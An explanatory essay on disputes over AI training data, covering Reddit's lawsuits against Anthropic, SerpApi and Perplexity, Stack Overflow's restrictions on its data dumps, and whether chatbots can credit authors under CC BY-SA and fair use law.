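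A company can charge for access only if it can act against those who take the content without paying. Reddit can't sue for copyright infringement over its users' posts, because it has only a non-exclusive licence to them. Instead, it has relied on its contract with visitors in its case against Anthropic, and on a law against breaking digital locks in its case against SerpApi and Perplexity.

#### Anthropic

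Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots collected its posts to train Claude, and that they visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said they had stopped. It makes five claims, all under California law:

- *Breach of contract.* Reddit's user agreement forbids scraping without its written consent, and Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted the agreement by using the site.
- *Trespass to chattels.* This is interference with somebody else's movable property, here Reddit's servers.
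- *Interference with contract.* Reddit has promised its users some privacy, and says Anthropic disrupted those agreements.
- *Unjust enrichment.* Anthropic allegedly gained something at Reddit's expense that it ought to pay for.
- *Unfair competition.* A California statute forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

None of these claims requires Reddit to own the posts. Anthropic replied that they were really copyright claims, an argument that depends on a two-part test in the federal Copyright Act. The Act overrides a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right the claim protects is equivalent to copyright. It does not override a claim that requires an "extra element" that changes its nature, such as a broken promise. Rijo reports that Judge Thompson thought Reddit's content probably met the first part of the test, but found an extra element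 in every claim and so sent the case back to the state court in San Francisco.

Some of Thompson's wording went further than that decision needed. Thompson wrote in the order that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound" by the user agreement, but was working from Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain", and Reddit will have to prove in the state court that there was one. People who open an account click to accept its terms, but it is much less obvious whether a company agrees to them when its bot downloads a public page. Anthropic's lawyer did accept at the hearing, however, that the agreement admits bots to the site and forbids scraping.

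Even if the contract is valid, Anthropic can still argue, as Bright Data did successfully against X, that federal copyright law overrides the ban on scraping. Reddit's claim about its servers seems the hardest to describe as a copyright claim. It may also be worth the least, unless the bots noticeably slowed the site down or raised its costs.

#### SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's other case concerns the excerpts of its posts that appear in Google's search results. Reddit says Perplexity collected them with SerpApi's tool to feed Perplexity's own search product. The complaint argues that the scrapers couldn't get the material from Reddit directly, so they took it from Google. It alleges that SerpApi and two other scraping firms opened almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. It also says that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold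 after Reddit told it to stop.

The digital lock in this case is SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots out of its search results. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a lock only if the lock operates with the copyright owner's authority. The owner of most Reddit posts is the user who wrote them, and users have presumably never heard of SearchGuard. Reddit argues that they authorised it indirectly, because users license their posts to Reddit under its user agreement, and Reddit lets Google show them under a contract that requires Google to guard against unauthorised access. The court accepted this argument at an early stage, reasoning that owners need only authorise protective measures in general, according to Loeb & Loeb.

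Google failed to establish the same link in its own suit against SerpApi. A California judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because Google had not plausibly alleged that the people whose work appeared in the results had authorized its system, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google filed a new version in August with details of its licensing terms.

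The court also found Reddit's claim of lost profits plausible, because other AI developers had paid for its content under contract and SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to do the same. It accepted that Reddit's reputation might suffer if posts that users had deleted survived elsewhere, since people discuss their health and relationships on Reddit partly because they can delete what they wrote. Reddit does own a little of the content, because the company itself has written tens of thousands of posts and comments.

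*Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a post on the legal blog Internet Cases, concludes that companies with detailed licensing contracts may now be better placed to sue under the DMCA's anticircumvention provisions. That gives Reddit a reason to sign contracts even at modest prices, since each one helps it show that its content has a market and that its partners have to protect it. AI developers that pay also benefit from the lawsuits, which make it riskier for their competitors to take the content for free.

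On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case continue. One further claim failed because SearchGuard controls who can see the results but not what people do with them afterwards. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Reddit has not yet proved any of them. Perplexity had argued that it only bought data from someone else and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Engelmayer was not persuaded, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity chose and ran the searches itself. The case was still going on in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire Proskauer Rose, a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

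#### The objection from the open web

In *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (Techdirt, 2025), Mike Masnick, the technology blog's founder, argues that the lawsuit is dangerous even for people who like Reddit and dislike AI. Masnick objects that Reddit is suing over visits to Google's pages, using copyrights that belong to its users, when a licence to publish their posts doesn't give it a right to sue over them. He adds that Perplexity links to the posts it uses, as a search engine does, and that the web has always depended on people building tools on top of other people's sites. If a company can lock public pages by adding a test for bots, search engines and archives would need permission for work they now do freely.

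Engelmayer ruled that the law doesn't reserve such lawsuits for copyright owners, which answers part of this objection. Masnick (2026) had repeated the objection a few days earlier, pointing out that none of the companies Reddit sued had signed Reddit's contract with Google. That is true, but a law against bypassing technical protections applies even to those who haven't signed a contract, which is why it is so useful to Reddit.

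The worry about the wider web is harder to dismiss, because many public pages now test for bots and the reasoning in Reddit's case could apply to a good number of them, whether the visitor is a rich AI company or a student with a small research project. But a lock needs the copyright owners' authority, which is why Google's first complaint failed, and a mere request to stay away is not a lock. Websites make such requests in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages bots should leave alone. In December 2025, in a case that the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI, a New York judge ruled that ignoring the file doesn't break the law on digital locks (Sookman, 2025).

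### Really Simple Licensing

Only a large site can negotiate a contract worth $60 million a year or pay for lawsuits like these. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is meant to be an alternative that smaller publishers can also use. A site using RSL states its terms in a form that bots can read, including its price and how AI developers should credit it. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and the magazine publisher People Inc. were among its backers in September 2025.

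RSL follows the model of music licensing. In the United States, radio stations pay societies such as ASCAP and BMI, which represent many songwriters and share out the money, so stations don't have to negotiate with each songwriter. RSL includes a clearing house that is meant to deal with AI developers on behalf of many sites, so that a forum with ten thousand readers doesn't need to hire a lawyer to sell its archive.

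Reddit gave its support even though it already had two valuable contracts. One possible explanation, from María Garcia of the news site Implicator.ai, is that even publishers with contracts see some benefit in standard prices. Reddit would also benefit if paying became normal, because its lawsuits would then be against companies that had ignored an accepted practice.

Radio stations pay because playing a song in public without permission infringes copyright and the societies enforce their rights. RSL has no comparable legal backing while AI developers can argue that training is fair use. When CJR described the scheme in October 2025, no major AI company had agreed to honour it. A list of prices also doesn't block access any more than robots.txt does, so a bot that ignored it would probably not break the law that Reddit is using against SerpApi. The list might help a site show that a developer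 knew its terms, which would matter more in a contract case like the one against Anthropic.

RSL would be even less useful for answers on Stack Exchange. The company could publish a price for using its servers, but anyone who lawfully gets an answer elsewhere can already copy it for free if they follow the terms of CC BY-SA.

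## Closing off the free copies

On its product page, Stack Overflow advertises OverflowAPI as "continuous access to Stack Overflow's public dataset" for training language models. For years the company also gave that dataset away in a quarterly data dump. Paying customers get new posts sooner and in a more convenient form, but an AI developer that only wants the archive has little reason to pay if it can download it for free.

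The company also wants customers to keep paying for old posts. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* calls the company's partnerships a subscription service and says that loss of access is "retroactive", meaning that partners who lose it must retrain their models without the data. That demand would have little effect if a former partner could download the same posts under a licence that allows commercial use. It is also hard to see how the company would check compliance.

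### The founders' guarantee

Contributors cared about the dump because it protected their work from the company. Permission to copy an answer is of little use if the site goes offline or blocks anyone who tries to copy it. Spolsky explained on the company's podcast that the founders had planned for the possibility that a later owner would fill the site with pop-up advertisements or charge people to read it. Anybody could then take the latest download and start a clean version elsewhere.

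When Stack Overflow (2009) announced the first data dump, it said that contributors had shared their knowledge freely and that it was "happy to return the favor". It had taken some time to release the data because it was afraid of publishing private information by accident. A year later, Stack Overflow's *Introducing Stack Exchange Data Explorer* (2010) called the arrangement "our contract with the community". The Data Explorer was a web tool for searching the data without downloading the whole archive, which was then a little over 700 megabytes.

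The firm that hosted the dumps closed at the end of 2013, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, took over hosting. An up-to-date copy therefore remained on servers that Stack Overflow didn't control. The company's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) encouraged people to build on the data "any way you want", as long as they gave credit. It mentioned machine learning contests among the uses the company had enjoyed seeing.

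### The missing dump of June 2023

The quarterly upload ran automatically until 28 March 2023, when Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told a database engineer to turn it off. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, later published most of their conversation. AMtwo warned that people would notice a missing upload, and suggested first explaining the decision on Meta, the site where contributors discuss the network. Chandrasekar asked whether the company knew who was downloading the files. It didn't, because the Internet Archive doesn't require a login. Chandrasekar decided to disable the upload "for now" and make a plan with the community team in the coming weeks. The company still hadn't told contributors when it laid off 58 employees, including AMtwo, on 10 May.

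In April, Chandrasekar had told Wired that sites whose text goes into language models "absolutely should be compensated". Chandrasekar said AI developers were getting Stack Overflow's posts for free through data dumps, the API and scraping.

On 7 June, two days into the moderators' strike, a user called Data Dude asked on Meta why the new dump hadn't appeared. AMtwo answered on 9 June that the company had deliberately stopped it more than two months before the strike. Jody Bailey, the chief technology officer, confirmed this later that day. Bailey said the company wanted to protect its data from "being misused by companies building LLMs" (large language models) and had stopped the dump until it could put "guardrails" in place. It was also looking for ways to restrict the API and the Data Explorer. Most of the company's developers learned of the decision from Meta, and Bailey apologised to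 them in an internal message that Ericson published in *The data dump diversion*.

The strikers added the return of the dumps to their demands, as DevClass reported. On 13 June Philippe Beaudette, the vice-president of community, announced that the dumps would resume. He said the company had meant only to pause them while it learned who used them and how. Contributors replied that taking a file away doesn't show who downloads it. Chandrasekar's question to AMtwo does suggest that the company wanted this information, but four days earlier Bailey had given a different reason. Ericson heard that the company's engineers were instrumental in the reversal. The last file reached the Internet Archive on 16 June.

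The pause would probably not have hurt AI developers much. Ericson pointed out that the company had acted a year and a half too late to keep its text out of ChatGPT, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021, and that developers could still scrape the pages. Meta used a dump to train its first LLaMA model, contrary to one contributor's claim that nobody trained on the dumps because developers took the posts from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. But a developer without a dump could get most of the text elsewhere.

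### A login and a promise

On 12 July 2024, two months after it announced the agreement with OpenAI, the company said it would stop uploading dumps to the Internet Archive. Contributors would have to log in, accept conditions, and download the dumps from the company's own servers. One condition, quoted in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, was a promise not to transfer the file to others "without permission from Stack Overflow". Moderators who had seen earlier drafts said those drafts were worse.

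The company later softened the wording. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, has the later text in full on its *Stack Exchange* page. The downloader agrees that the file is for personal use and for "projects that do not include training a large language model", and that the company may refuse future downloads to anyone who distributes the file for such training. The text mentions no other penalty.

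heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI and the rest of the world* (2024) reported that the company mainly wanted to make developers of language models follow its guidelines on "socially responsible AI". A contributor with a very high reputation, quoted in the same article, objected that the company was still selling the data for AI and simply didn't want developers to get it for free. Both descriptions could be true. The company has no objection to training as such, since it sells a product for that purpose, and its guidelines expect AI developers to give something back.

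AMtwo was also angry about how the company made the change. In 2023 Beaudette had promised to ask people which features they wanted in the API and the dumps, but the survey covered only the API. The company then switched off the old upload before the new system was ready, so no dump appeared in July 2024. AMtwo wanted both systems to run side by side for a quarter.

The new system supplied one site at a time, so a complete copy of the network required 364 separate downloads. When a volunteer called Journeyman Geek suggested keeping a full backup outside the company's control, Beaudette replied, in another thread on the announcement, "I'll see that we get it to you." Journeyman Geek put in a request that August. LunarWatcher, a former Stack Overflow moderator, reports in *Stack Exchange data dump downloader and transformer* that the request was still unfilled in May 2025, after many reminders,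 and blames the company's indifference to contributors. The company may simply have given the request a low priority.

The official dumps still come out every quarter. According to Stack Exchange's help page, contributors can download one by opening their settings on a particular site and ticking a box saying they don't intend to use the file for training. The files have traditionally contained posts and their edit histories, comments, votes, badges, public user details and links between questions. They don't include images, so an answer that depends on a screenshot or diagram may make little sense.

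### Limits on automated visitors

The company had made the dump harder to get, but a program could still collect the pages themselves. In September 2024 Stack Exchange's announcement on Meta described four new restrictions on "unauthorized automated access":

- Microsoft's search engine, Bing, may store less of each page, which could affect its chatbot and its page previews.
- Programs running on Microsoft's cloud service can request only a limited number of pages. The company extended this to Google's and Amazon's cloud services in October.
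- Only "known and recognized search engines" may index the network's chat rooms.
- Scripts that don't use the API face a general limit, which the company first expected to set at about 60 requests a minute. It took effect on 10 December.

Contributors gave the announcement a score of −271. Many rely on scripts to find spam or check reported posts, and one moderator showed that loading a single page could generate nearly 60 requests. The company exempted the API, the chat rooms and moderators working on their own sites, and asked for a list of other tools that might need help. It said people using an ordinary browser shouldn't notice any difference.

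Another contributor argued that if every site admitted only recognised search engines, no new search engine could ever become useful. Someone pointed out in reply that the restriction applied only to chat for the time being. But the principle matters more than the chat rooms, because a new search engine needs to crawl many sites before anyone has heard of it, and a site that chooses which search engines to recognise will tend to pick those that are already large.

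### Whether the promise breaks the licence

Many contributors think the company is breaking CC BY-SA by making people promise not to train language models. Their argument has four steps:

1. Contributors own their posts and have licensed them to everyone under CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use and says nothing against training.
2. Anyone who passes on a work under that licence may not add terms or technical locks that restrict what recipients can do under it.
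3. The company passes on the posts in the dump, and adds a term about training.
4. The company is therefore breaching the licence, and the authors could sue it for infringing their copyright.

AMtwo adds that the company's terms of service require the dump to be under CC BY-SA, and predicts that the company will lose in court if it tries to prevent commercial use.

The company could rely on the platform licence as a defence. The second step applies only to those who need CC BY-SA to distribute posts, and the company doesn't need it if it holds a separate, looser licence. Even the narrower wording in force before 2018 might cover a data dump, since a free download for users is much easier to call a service than a sale to OpenAI is.

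The company has always presented the dumps as Creative Commons data, which weakens this defence. If it now relied on its private licence, it would have to explain why its terms promise CC BY-SA for public content. It also couldn't cancel the permission contributors have given everyone. Anyone who downloads the dump can still use each answer under CC BY-SA, and the downloader's promise to the company would be a separate contract.

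The company could also say that it is only controlling a service. CC BY-SA doesn't require anyone to supply copies, so the company could legally stop making dumps at any time, and it can ask for a login. If someone breaks the promise, the stated penalty is that the company may refuse to serve them again, but they keep the files they already have. On this view, the company is choosing whom to serve in future without restricting anyone's use of the posts.

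Contributors can answer that the licence forbids extra terms, whatever the penalty for breaking them. A researcher who needs a new dump every quarter will hesitate to do something the licence allows if it could cut off their access to later ones. The main question is whether discouraging a permitted use in this way counts as restricting it.

The contributors' objection was strong against the first version, because the right to pass copies on is central to CC BY-SA and the company wanted people to ask permission first. It is weaker against the revised promise, where the company's defence about the service seems at least as good. That defence would look much weaker if the company sued someone for training on a dump or tried to have a copy taken down.

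For now the argument is mostly theoretical. In July 2024 Beaudette said that answers to the legal questions would come early the following week, but more than a month later a commenter under Stack Exchange's *Data dumps updates and bug fixes* (2024) complained that they hadn't. Over a year after the change, Meta's list of questions about the dumps included whether the company had ever refused anyone a download.

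### Copies made by volunteers

Volunteers now download each new dump and republish it, which CC BY-SA allows if they keep the credits. The Internet Archive hosts a 91.6-gigabyte copy with data up to the end of December 2025. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) calls this copy an "unofficial replacement" for the company's own uploads. The same files are on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. People who download a torrent can also supply pieces to others, so no single host can take it offline. A later copy, *Stack Exchange data dump*, runs to 31 March 2026.

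AMtwo had predicted that dumps would end up on the Internet Archive whether or not the company uploaded them. The volunteers' copy defeats much of the purpose of the login, because an AI developer can download it without promising anything. The company's rules still make using the free copy a little less respectable, which may matter to a large developer with cautious lawyers, but they can hardly stop anyone from getting the posts.

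But volunteers can't fully replace the old arrangement. A torrent works only while people keep sharing it, and in September 2024 eight people were sharing one of the new dumps and four were sharing another. The volunteers also depend on the company for new files. If it stopped releasing them, volunteers would have to scrape millions of pages under the limits on automated access.

Contributors have also begun to doubt the official dumps, where they found invented posts in August 2025. The volunteers say these posts, which they describe as watermarks or "data poisoning", started with the June 2025 release. They had found none in the December release when they published it. One person compared the full contents of several smaller sites and found additions but no changes to real posts, according to comments in *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*. Ericson had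 mentioned the idea of a trap like this in 2023. A fake entry can reveal who copied a map or a dictionary, but Ericson thought it would be of little use once a language model had processed the text. Fake posts might still help the company trace a republished dump to the account that downloaded it.

Even a few fake posts are a nuisance to researchers, who need to know that their data is what people actually wrote. The volunteers publish a list of the patterns they have found so that others can filter out the fake posts. They also keep their own list of checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The volunteers say the company has quietly updated its official checksums, so they don't rely on those.

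The old copies remain valuable too. Stack Exchange closed its Windows Phone site some years ago, and the current dumps don't include it. In their notes, the volunteers refer readers to the last official version on the Internet Archive, where the answers are still available after the site's closure, as the founders intended.

### Reddit's move towards logins

Reddit's users have much less of this protection. Their posts don't carry a public licence like CC BY-SA, so a volunteer who published a complete archive of Reddit would need permission from a vast number of authors or a copyright exception. *Data Does Not Want to Be Free* reported that when Reddit announced charges for its API in 2023, it also changed its rules to forbid training on its data without its permission. According to Ericson, the charges shut out apps and bots that volunteers had built.

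The login plan of October 2026 affects ordinary readers more directly. In the second quarter of that year, 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors, or about 60%, weren't logged in, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026). The share was still nearly 59% in the third quarter, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026).

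However, Reddit won't put everything behind a login. Fischer reports that people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked post. The company hasn't decided what else visitors without an account may read. It won't ask for real names, and a private mode in its app will let people browse without affecting their account, though they will still need one.

Huffman said the reasons for the change were better advertising, a better experience for users and protection from scraping. The company says most unauthorised scraping happens on pages that anyone can open. But advertising would be a good reason even if nobody scraped Reddit, because logged-in users are about five times as active and tell the company more about their interests. Huffman says he resisted the change for a long time because he believed in the open internet. Reddit will keep licensing its posts, so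 AI developers with contracts may soon have easier access to many conversations than casual readers do.

### Whether the restrictions are justified

Both companies have a real problem with scrapers. *Ongoing community data protection* describes AI developers without contracts disguising their bots as ordinary cloud services to get past Stack Overflow's defences. A badly behaved bot can slow a site for everyone, and its owner pays nothing towards the servers. In The Stack Overflow Podcast's *How Stack Overflow fends off scraping bots*, Josh Zhang, an engineer who defends the network, describes constantly trying to stop attacks without blocking legitimate users. Limits on how fast a program may request pages seem reasonable, especially with an API available for people who need more.

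This argument doesn't work for the data dump. One upload every three months costs a company very little, and it reduces scraping, because someone who has all the posts in one file doesn't need to fetch millions of pages. The dump doesn't compete with OverflowAPI's supply of new posts, only with the sale of the archive, which everyone already had permission to copy.

Stack Exchange contributors chose to let strangers profit from their answers. Reddit users have given the public no such permission, so the argument against unpaid use is stronger there. Many Stack Exchange contributors dislike how AI developers use this freedom, particularly when they give no credit, but some who objected in 2023 said they were happy for language models to learn from their answers and had joined because the data was open to everyone.

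The restrictions are hardest on people with little money. A large AI developer can sign a contract, run its own scrapers or download a volunteer's copy. A student who wants to train a small language model on programming questions can't honestly tick the company's box and probably can't afford a subscription. *Ongoing community data protection* says that academic researchers, and communities guarding their work against "unexpected systemic failure", should be able to carry on as before. Journeyman Geek asked for a copy for the second purpose and still didn't have it more than a year later.

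## Whether AI systems can credit the people they learned from

Anyone who reuses a Stack Exchange answer under CC BY-SA has to give the author's name, a link to the original, a link to the licence and a note of any changes. Version 4.0 of the licence lets reusers do this in any reasonable way, and linking to a page with the details may be enough. A blogger can fit the credit in one line under a copied answer, and a chatbot can do the same if its software can identify which answer it is using.

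This duty applies only when someone shares the answer, or an adaptation of it, with the public. A company can copy every answer on the network to its own servers without having to credit anyone. The dispute is therefore mostly about the text that AI developers' chatbots produce and, for some developers, the models they release.

### One question answered twice

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why a Python program misses some items when it deletes things from a list while looping over it. (Each deletion moves the later items up one place, so the loop steps over one of them.)

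With retrieval, the software fetches an answer that Marta wrote and Leila later updated. The model then explains the programmer's mistake and offers Leila's code, with the variables renamed to match the programmer's. The software still has the link, names and licence that came with the post, so it can add a line under the reply: "Adapted from an answer by Marta and Leila on Stack Overflow, CC BY-SA 4.0, variable names changed." If the software fetched five pages, it may credit one that the model didn't use, or attach Marta's name to something Marta never wrote. But developers can work on such mistakes because the software has the necessary information.

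Without retrieval, the programmer may get the same explanation and almost the same code, but training leaves no record of where they came from. If the programmer asks for a source, the model can only predict what one would look like, so the link it writes may lead to a different question or to a page that doesn't exist.

A contributor called Gantendo wrote in *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI* that language models and attribution are "fundamentally incompatible". That is about right for a model that relies only on its training, but too pessimistic for one that retrieves sources.

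### Looking for the source afterwards

After a model writes a reply, its developer can also search the training text for matching passages. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, offers a similar check in Copilot, its coding assistant. When a suggestion matches public code, Copilot can show where that code appears and under which licence. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the full training text of the institute's models and finds word-for-word matches within seconds. Searching Stack Exchange posts is easier still, because anyone can build a searchable index from a data dump.

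A match doesn't prove that the model got the passage from that page. Programmers have pasted popular answers into thousands of projects, often without credit, so the search may find someone who copied an answer before it finds the author. Renaming a few variables can hide a match. Outsiders also can't run the search on most commercial models, because the developers don't publish their training text.

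Researchers have also tried to estimate influence, meaning how much a reply would change if a particular document had been missing from training. This takes a lot of computing for a large model, and for a common question it would probably produce a very long list of pages, each with a tiny share of the responsibility. Copyright protects wording, not ideas, so it doesn't require credit for this kind of influence. When the software can't name an author, therefore, the licence often doesn't require it to.

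| What the chatbot produces | Whether CC BY-SA calls for credit, if it applies | Whether the software can find the author |
|---|---|---|
| A passage from a post it has just looked up | Yes | Yes |
| A long passage of code, nearly word for word, from training | Probably | Often, by searching for matches |
| The same code with new names and a different order | Possibly | Seldom |
| A general explanation in new words | No | No |

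The third row is the difficult case because a court could decide that a thorough rewrite of someone's function is still an adaptation, and a search for matching text would miss it.

### What Stack Overflow promised

When Stack Overflow announced its agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, contributors immediately asked about credit. Rosie replied for the company on Meta that "Having credit attributed is a non-negotiable for us" and that its partners had committed to doing it "in a license-compliant way". OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) contains a vaguer promise to "provide attribution to the Stack Overflow community within ChatGPT".

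One contributor pointed out that these statements were hard to reconcile. OpenAI had no way to train a model on people's answers and keep track of whose they were, so if it had to give proper credit for everything, it couldn't use the answers for training. But the announcement also said that the answers would help improve its models. Most likely, the promise to give credit covers posts that ChatGPT looks up and displays, but not what the models learn. The contributor asked for the wording of the agreement, which would have settled the question.

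Contributors also objected to the phrase "the Stack Overflow community". Wikipedia's editors agree when they contribute that a link to the article is enough credit. Stack Exchange contributors have not agreed to this, so anyone who reuses an answer must credit the people who wrote it. Stack Overflow seems to share this view, since it complained that AI developers gave no credit to "the original creator".

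The strength of the objection depends on what the user sees. A reply that only mentions Stack Overflow falls well short of what the licence requires. A link straight to the answer may satisfy version 4.0 of the licence, since the linked page shows the authors' names, the licence and every earlier version of the answer. AI search products, including those of OpenAI and Google, generally show such links. Older versions of the licence don't expressly allow a link to replace a name, so contributors have a somewhat better case for posts from before 2018.

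Even a valid credit may do little for the author. Few people will see a name that appears only after a click if the chatbot has already solved their problem, and readers who never visit the site can't vote for the answer. Some contributors don't mind. Dodds, a very occasional contributor, writes in *Acceptable answers only* that attribution was the only reward they ever expected. Dodds thinks it would be an improvement if ChatGPT gave better answers and named its sources, after years of AI developers quietly taking the data dump.

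### The argument that AI developers infringe copyright

Many contributors believe that AI developers are already infringing their copyright. They reason that the answers are under CC BY-SA, and that a model trained on them, or the text it produces, is an adaptation. Anyone who shares an adaptation must credit the authors and offer it under the same licence, and AI developers normally do neither. Travis J, who made this case in the discussion of the OpenAI partnership, called it "a clear violation".

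If this were right, Meta would have had to release its first LLaMA model under CC BY-SA and name a very large number of authors, because it trained the model on Stack Exchange answers.

Almost nobody disputes that the answers are licensed under CC BY-SA, although a one-line command may not be protected by copyright. AI developers don't claim to release their models on share-alike terms. The argument depends on whether anything they release is an adaptation of the answers, and whether they need the licence at all.

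#### Whether a model or its output is an adaptation

Version 4.0 of the licence defines an adaptation as something based on the original that changes it in a way that needs permission under copyright law. The licence has no test of its own, so a contributor has to show that the model or the reply contains some of the answer's expression, not just that the answer was useful in training.

Nobody can read an answer in a model's internal numbers, but a model that can repeat a long answer nearly word for word must in some sense have stored it. If courts treated such a model as an adaptation, the rule would most burden developers who let people download their models. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its main models on its own servers and shares only their output with the public.

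Most output probably resembles no single answer. Another contributor, Poscat, told Travis J that training was widely thought to be fair use in the United States because it transforms the material. Travis J replied that training was "rather benign" on its own and that the harm comes when a model generates text. Travis J argued that a model has few examples of obscure problems to learn from and often repeats them verbatim, especially code. This is plausible, although models also memorise passages that appear very often. A contributor who sued would need examples of a model repeating their own answers.

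A federal judge in California is finding the same distinction difficult in a lawsuit that music publishers brought against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which blend many songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained of not being able to find out which categories of output the case was about.

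#### Whether a paying developer needs the public licence

OpenAI and Google can say that they have permission from the company and don't need CC BY-SA. This argument works only if the platform licence is separate and looser, and its wording before 2018 may be too narrow.

Gantendo raised a different problem. OpenAI had used Stack Exchange posts before it had any contract, through the Common Crawl archive, which includes Stack Overflow's pages. The moderator rene answered that this was a matter between the posts' authors and OpenAI, and that Stack Overflow could only get something in return for use "going forward". That seems right, but it offers Stack Overflow's customers little reassurance, because the company can promise not to sue them over past use but can't give up claims that belong to contributors.

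### Fair use in American courts

CC BY-SA doesn't restrict uses that copyright law allows without permission. Version 4.0 states that the licence does not apply to these uses and that people needn't follow its conditions for them. So if training is fair use, an AI developer can train on an answer without crediting anyone or sharing anything, as it could with a novel.

Poscat cited a 2023 article by Creative Commons, the organisation that wrote the licence, as agreeing that training is fair use. Creative Commons has since taken a more cautious position in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), which explains that the licence conditions don't apply to AI training in many cases but might in others, and that broad exceptions in some countries make such training lawful whatever the licence.

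American courts consider four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. In June 2025 two California judges ruled for AI developers on training. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes the first decision, which held that training on books was fair use but Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. The second, *Kadrey v. Meta*, held that Meta's training on books by 13 authors was also fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both judges limited their conclusions to the evidence before them. A month before the rulings, the US Copyright Office had reported that some training would qualify as fair use and some wouldn't. Meta's opponents have asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th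 Circ., Authors Say*.

The part about pirated books is mostly irrelevant to Stack Exchange, because the licence lets anyone make copies and the company used to distribute them.

#### The Ross decision

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, held that Ross's copying of 2,243 headnotes was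 not fair use.

Ross's customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public court opinions. The court thought this made little difference. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court looked at the purpose of the training, and that Ross used the headnotes to help people find the law, as Westlaw did, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court treated each one as a complete work. It also noted that Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions and had used the headnotes because it was easier.

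Parts of this reasoning suit Stack Exchange contributors. Programmers use both Stack Overflow and chatbots to fix errors, and often use a chatbot instead of the site. Each answer is a complete work, even if it is a small part of the training text. The court also distinguished Ross from Google Books, whose search tool could send readers to the books Google had scanned. A chatbot that links to the answers it uses is more like Google Books, so giving credit may help developers' defence.

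But the judges kept their ruling narrow. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system created no new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning on chatbots very soon.

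Contributors would also find it harder than Thomson Reuters did to show damage to their market, because they let everyone use their answers for free. Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes and sold access to them, so it could point to customers who had switched to Ross. Stack Overflow has lost visitors and could lose sales, but the contributors own the copyright in the answers.

#### Whether the contracts themselves matter

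The companies' contracts could affect the fair-use question. In a group of cases against OpenAI in New York, the defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replied in a brief that there is now a market in licences for AI training and that unpaid training harms it. If the court agrees, each deal like Reddit's or Stack Overflow's is a small piece of evidence that training without permission costs someone money.

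This would help a newspaper or a record company more than a contributor. When an AI developer copies an answer from Stack Exchange without paying, Stack Exchange loses the fee. The author loses credit, which has no obvious place in fair use.

### Text and data mining in Europe

The European Union has no general fair-use rule, but a 2019 copyright directive includes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Universities and similar institutions may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Everyone else may do so for any purpose unless the copyright owner has opted out. For online material, owners should opt out in a form that software can read. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

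It isn't clear who could opt out on Stack Exchange. The contributors own the copyright, but they don't control the site's robots.txt or the hidden parts of its pages, where such notices usually go. The company controls both, but it holds only a non-exclusive licence, and a court might not accept it as the owner's representative.

Developers could still train on the answers after an effective opt-out. They would lose the exception but could rely on CC BY-SA, which allows copying for any purpose. They would have to meet the licence's conditions for anything they shared that counted as an adaptation, which would be useful to contributors who want credit more than a ban.

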